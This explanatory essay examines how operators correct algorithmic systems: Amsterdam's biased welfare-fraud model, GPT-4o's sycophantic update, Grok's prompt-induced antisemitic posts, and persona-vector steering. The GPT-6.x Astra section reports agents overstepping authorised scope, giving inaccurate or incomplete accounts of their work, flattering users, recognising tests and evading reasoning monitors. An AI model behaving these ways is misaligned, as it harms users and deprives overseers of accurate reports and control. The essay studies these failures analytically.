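The training data had two weaknesses. Its label, "investigation worthy", recorded staff's past conclusions, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

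The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also ran the same check on its caseworkers, which operators seldom do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

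### Four ways to measure the same bias

These comparisons use the city's chosen measure of fairness, which is the share of all people in a group who were wrongly flagged. The city argued that all groups should bear the burden of wrongful investigations equally. Lighthouse Reports also calculated three other common measures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
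| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with sound applications who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures indicate bias against non-Dutch applicants. The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the last measure, because its flags against them were more likely to be wrong.

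A conflict of this kind can arise even when a model has the same error rates for both groups. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 Dutch applications and 400 of 1,000 non-Dutch applications contain serious errors. A model catches 75% of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It makes 150 correct and 80 wrongful flags among the Dutch applications, and 300 correct and 60 wrongful flags among the non-Dutch ones. About 35% of the flags on Dutch applications are therefore wrong, compared with 17% of those on non-Dutch applications. The city's measure, wrongful flags as a share of all applications, is also unequal, at 8% for Dutch applicants and 6% for non-Dutch applicants. To equalise it by changing only the treatment of non-Dutch applicants, the city would have to flag another 20 of their sound applications. This would raise the risk of a wrongful flag on a sound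 non-Dutch application to 13%, while the risk for a sound Dutch application would stay at 10%.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that a model can't have both equal error rates and equally trustworthy predictions for two groups, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or groups with the same underlying rate of the outcome being predicted. A more accurate model can still come closer to meeting both standards at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

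Amsterdam therefore had to define fairness before it could try to make the model fair, and it could not settle that definition through engineering. Even if the model met the city's target exactly, people who preferred another measure could still call the result biased.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the bias by giving some past cases more influence on the model than others. Among cases labeled "investigation worthy", staff gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. They did the reverse for the remaining cases.

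Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the training data have the label, compared with 40 of 100 Western applicants. If each labelled non-Western case is given a weight of 0.83 and each labelled Western case a weight of 1.25, the weighted total for each group is about 50. Swapping the two weights for the unlabelled cases brings those totals to about 50 as well. A model trained on the weighted data is then much less likely to use facts associated with a non-Western background as warning signs.

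This worked on the earlier applications. Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city claimed in the Dutch Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong had grown. The gap between parents and people without children, which the city hadn't examined, had grown too. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women worse off without anybody noticing.

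### How the bias reversed in the live pilot

Between June and August 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city had built the model to flag fewer people than the old process did, but it flagged more, and it was no better at identifying the cases that deserved investigation.

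The published accounts disagree about the caseworkers' role. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the staff's screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city couldn't have directly compared the model's screening with the staff's during the pilot.

The model probably flagged too many applications because it was trained on files in which more than half of the cases were suspicious, so it gave ordinary applications scores that were too high. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the 0.56 threshold, but it found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Several things could have contributed to the reversal.

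Reweighting can overcorrect. Whether the groups have equal shares of wrongful flags depends on both the model and the applicants, so the balance can shift when the applicants change. Suppose the original model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 4 percentage points more often than Dutch applicants in the test, and reweighting removed exactly 4 points. If the original model's gap among new applicants would have been only 1 point, the same correction would leave Dutch applicants wrongly flagged 3 points more often.

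Chance could also account for some of it. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap at least that large would arise by luck about one time in six. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, the chance would be about one in thirty. The people deciding whether a flag was correct may also have judged differently once their conclusions affected somebody's benefits. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations, so the city had no obvious next correction to make.

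### Whether ending the project was the right decision

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Amsterdam's first correction didn't produce the behaviour the city wanted, and the city chose not to try again, so its experience doesn't show that a second correction would have failed too.

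There is a good case for his decision. The city set the model's requirements in advance, tried it on a limited number of people, and ended it within months when it fell short. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model singled out vulnerable groups, and it suspended the model after journalists investigated it. Some people thought Amsterdam should have stopped earlier. Its Participation Council, an advisory group that includes benefit recipients, wrote in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that screening everybody with an algorithm was disproportionate.

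*The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) argues that some problems shouldn't have an algorithmic solution. One warning sign it gives is that characteristics such as ethnic origin influence nearly every piece of information the model could use. Removing nationality from such a model achieves little, because the remaining information still correlates with it.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was less comfortable with the outcome. Ending the project meant returning to caseworkers, so wrongful investigations would continue. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups that did worse in the pilot. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process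 discriminated, but she wanted the city to work on problems such as the rising cost of living instead of a better way to choose whom to investigate.

Amsterdam could easily stop using its system because its caseworkers were still there to do the job. Stopping would have been much harder for a city that had dismissed its caseworkers. Google could also easily drop the gorilla label, because its photo app was still useful without it.

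### Why the health-care repair went further

The health-care algorithm's fault had a known cause, and its maker already held the data needed to fix it. Patients' diagnoses measured their need independently of how much had been spent on them. Amsterdam had no independent record of which applications deserved investigation. Its reweighting could weaken a pattern in the old judgements, but it added no information about who had really made an error. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded from the health-care case that operators should remove this kind of bias by changing the labels and don't need a new statistical technique. That advice only helps operators who have a better label available.

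The operators also differed in how much error they could accept. Cutting the health-care bias by 84% was a success, even though 7,758 excess conditions remained. If Google had cut the hypothetical 1,000 mistakes by the same proportion, 160 people would still have been labelled as gorillas. Google needed this mistake to almost never happen, and only removing the word could ensure that.

The health-care repair looks better in this comparison partly because the 2019 study measured the 84% reduction on past records and included no pilot like Amsterdam's. Reweighting also seemed to have largely fixed Smart Check when it was tested on past applications, and its bias reversed only when the city used it on new applicants.

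## Changing how chatbots behave: GPT-4o, Grok and GPT-6.1 Astra

Amsterdam's welfare model gave each applicant one score, so the city could define a good result before it started. A chatbot writes text in response to almost anything, so the company that runs it can rarely specify the right reply in advance. The company usually wants broader qualities, such as honesty or a friendly tone, and has several tools for changing them.

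### The tools a chatbot's operator has

Training is the tool with the widest reach. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that has already learned to predict text, then train it on ideal replies written by people or by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Together, the signals and the weight given to each form the model's objective.

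Operators can also give a model written instructions in a system prompt that precedes every conversation. Changing the prompt takes far less time than retraining the model, but the effect depends on how the model interprets it.

Filters are separate programs that check a model's output and can block it. Fast Company Middle East reports that OpenAI uses classifiers to stop potentially unauthorised activity by its models, and that the company admits these checks can also pause legitimate work.

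Finally, an operator can roll back a release by replacing the new model with an earlier one, or withhold the new model. Both are forms of negative control, but a rollback also restores known behaviour. It can't produce behaviour that no earlier model had.

### How an update taught GPT-4o to flatter

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had run in ChatGPT since May 2024, to make its default personality "feel more intuitive and effective", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The April update also changed how the model used people's feedback, its memory of earlier chats and newer data.

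The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so the update failed on that point.

OpenAI had added a reward signal to the training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to replies. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

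An invented example shows how a small change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total rewards are

frank reply = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering reply = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The two rewards are equal when *w* is one third. Raising *w* from 0.30 to 0.36 changes each reward by less than 0.02, but the training now favours flattery over frankness.

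OpenAI had tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Suppose 1% of replies are flattering and each of three changes triples the odds of flattery. One change alone raises the share to about 3%, which testers could easily overlook. If the effects multiply, all three together raise the odds 27-fold and the share to about 21%.

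### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on trials by its own experts, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that research part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

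In the A/B test, people seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI's measures in such tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the company had just added to the reward. A model trained to win approval would probably do well on a measure of approval, whether or not its replies were good for people.

Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update that had good measurements. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had chosen to trust its measurements over a warning from people who had used the model at length, but it had not knowingly chosen a flattering model.

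The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI credited the new prompt with mitigating much of the problem but published no measurements, so it is hard to say how much the prompt alone could have achieved.

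The rollback of the GPT-4o update took effect within about five days of the first users receiving it. That is strong negative control over the model's outputs, but restoring an older model couldn't reverse anything that people had already done on the flattering model's advice, and ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also said it would let behaviour and personality problems block a launch, even when A/B test results were good. It planned to offer several personalities for users who disliked the default.

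The measures against flattery seem to have helped. In the system card for GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, OpenAI claimed significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy". OpenAI was judging its own product, and a model that flatters people less than GPT-4o did may still flatter them too much. But the claim is plausible, because once OpenAI had identified the behaviour, it could measure it in each new version and adjust the training.

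### Grok's instructions of July 2025

Unlike OpenAI's unwanted result, which came from training, xAI's came from written instructions. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, replies publicly to X users who mention its account. In June 2025, Musk complained that Grok was repeating the views of established media. In early July, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them well.

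On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text, but users had already spread screenshots.

Four days later xAI apologised and gave a different cause. It said an update to the software around the model, active for about 16 hours, had unexpectedly put retired instructions back into the prompt. These instructions told Grok not to fear offending people who were politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, as a human would. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its other values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

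An instruction to match the tone of a post has a very different effect when the post is a neo-Nazi's than when it is a joke or a friendly question, so it can seem harmless to someone who imagines only the latter. A few sentences had drastically changed Grok's behaviour within a day. xAI therefore had a powerful way to change its chatbot, but it had not predicted what the change would be.

If xAI's explanation is right, negative control failed as well, since the company had withdrawn those instructions but could not keep them out. Outsiders couldn't check the explanation because they couldn't run the same model with and without each line. xAI's deliberate change a few days earlier may also have contributed. xAI evidently didn't want praise of Hitler, but it did want a more provocative chatbot, and in asking for one it accepted a higher risk of provocation it didn't want.

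### The release OpenAI withheld

By 2026 OpenAI's models also worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with other software. An agent must keep working through difficulties without going beyond what the user has authorised. In September the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested on tasks so difficult or impossible that a model might exceed those limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when run without the live product's safeguards, compared with 0% for Astra.

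This suggests that OpenAI could train a model to stay within its limits, at least on that test. The announcement doesn't give the number of trials, and even 100 trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. Both findings can be true if Astra had learned to respect limits in situations like those in OpenAI's test but not in others.

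OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on how it described its work to users.

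Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that it was hard to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

This is the always/never dilemma again. Suppose an agent meets 100 obstacles, of which the user would want it to get past 90 and the other 10 are limits it should respect. A cautious agent gets past 60% of the permitted obstacles and 5% of the limits, so on average it wrongly gives up 36 times and oversteps 0.5 times. If training only makes the agent more persistent, those rates might rise to 90% and 20%, and it would wrongly give up 9 times but overstep twice. To improve on both counts, the agent has to get better at telling permitted obstacles from limits.

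OpenAI had not intended the overstepping and said that it would investigate the cause, which suggests that the company was unable to prevent it. But OpenAI chose to withhold the model, even though this also kept the model's improvements from customers. The company had promised in 2025 to make this sort of decision. It had given favourable measurements of GPT-4o more weight than a few testers' doubts about the model's behaviour, whereas it measured GPT-6.1 Astra's bad behaviour before the launch and gave it more weight than gains in capability.

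Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for this but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. An operator that can withhold a model may not always want to, particularly when a competitor is about to release one.

### The models that followed

OpenAI soon released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model from the same generation. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), it is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within its scope and to be honest about what it couldn't do. This doesn't show that it behaves better than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had to match the much higher standard set by GPT-6 Astra.

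On 17 November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had apparently avoided much of the overstepping it found in GPT-6.1 Astra, but it still couldn't get reports as complete as GPT-6 Astra's.

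OpenAI also found more signs that the new model could recognise when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that test results are therefore likely to become more misleading, and that similar scores may hide a decline. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass and then behave worse in use, which is a serious problem for an operator that relies on tests to decide what to release. The published results don't establish how large that difference is.

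Monitoring has become harder too. Models such as Astra write out reasoning before they act, and OpenAI uses software to check that reasoning for signs of misconduct. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading these checks. Fast Company Middle East reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that more capable models naturally provide less information about their work in plain language, and that OpenAI needed new methods to make them more "verbose". OpenAI thus wants fuller reasoning but does not yet know how to produce it reliably. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also got into outside platforms in a series of security incidents in 2026, so negative control over agents was not secure either.

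The general quality that OpenAI had wanted from GPT-4o also remained hard to achieve. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote after the November release that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that most of the reactions he had seen were negative, and that the model often struggled to work out what a user wanted. His article is one writer's reading of the responses, not a survey, but Altman's remark suggests that OpenAI partly agreed.

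Operators can change narrower habits more easily. OpenAI told developers that GPT-6 Astra tended to use lists and tables, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was more concise and direct by default. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's suggested instructions for changing such habits, including one that reserves lists for parallel or sequential information.

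Other suggested instructions deal with the balance between persistence and scope. GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear, which is the opposite of the fault in the shelved model. A developer who finds this too cautious can tell it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and continue. Under these instructions, the model should stop only if the scope changes substantially, it can't proceed, or the user has to decide something, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. OpenAI has in effect let its customers set part of the trade-off themselves. The guidance includes no figures for how often the model follows the instructions.

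### Changing a trait inside the model

Training and written instructions both act on a trait indirectly. Chen, Arditi and colleagues tried a more direct method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study from a research programme at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They used two small, openly available language models and studied three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts.

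While a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that influence the next word. The researchers had each model answer the same questions under instructions that encouraged a trait and under instructions that discouraged it. They averaged the activations in each condition and subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

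The result, *v*, is the persona vector for that trait. To steer the model, they added a multiple of *v* to its activations as it wrote:

new activations = old activations + *α* × *v*

A positive *α* strengthened the trait and a negative *α* weakened it, so the researchers could use the same operation for both positive and negative control by changing the sign. They also did not have to generate many drafts to find a rare behaviour.

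Strongly suppressing a trait while the model was writing could make the model worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers found that they could often avoid this by adding the vector for the unwanted trait during training. Training data that would normally push the model towards flattery does so less when the vector is already pushing it that way. After training, the researchers removed the vector, and the model had acquired less of the trait than it otherwise would have.

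These results count against the idea that trained systems can only be restrained. But they concern average levels of broad traits, not the reliability of any single answer. Another AI model also did the scoring, and large commercial models may respond differently.

Anthropic reported a broader success in August 2026, in a study where automated researchers, AI systems doing the work of human ones, mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. Mitigating a failure can mean making it rarer without eliminating it. Even if the ten were a random sample of the failures that operators face, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Somebody had also already identified these failures, whereas OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025 without a test that could have identified the problem.
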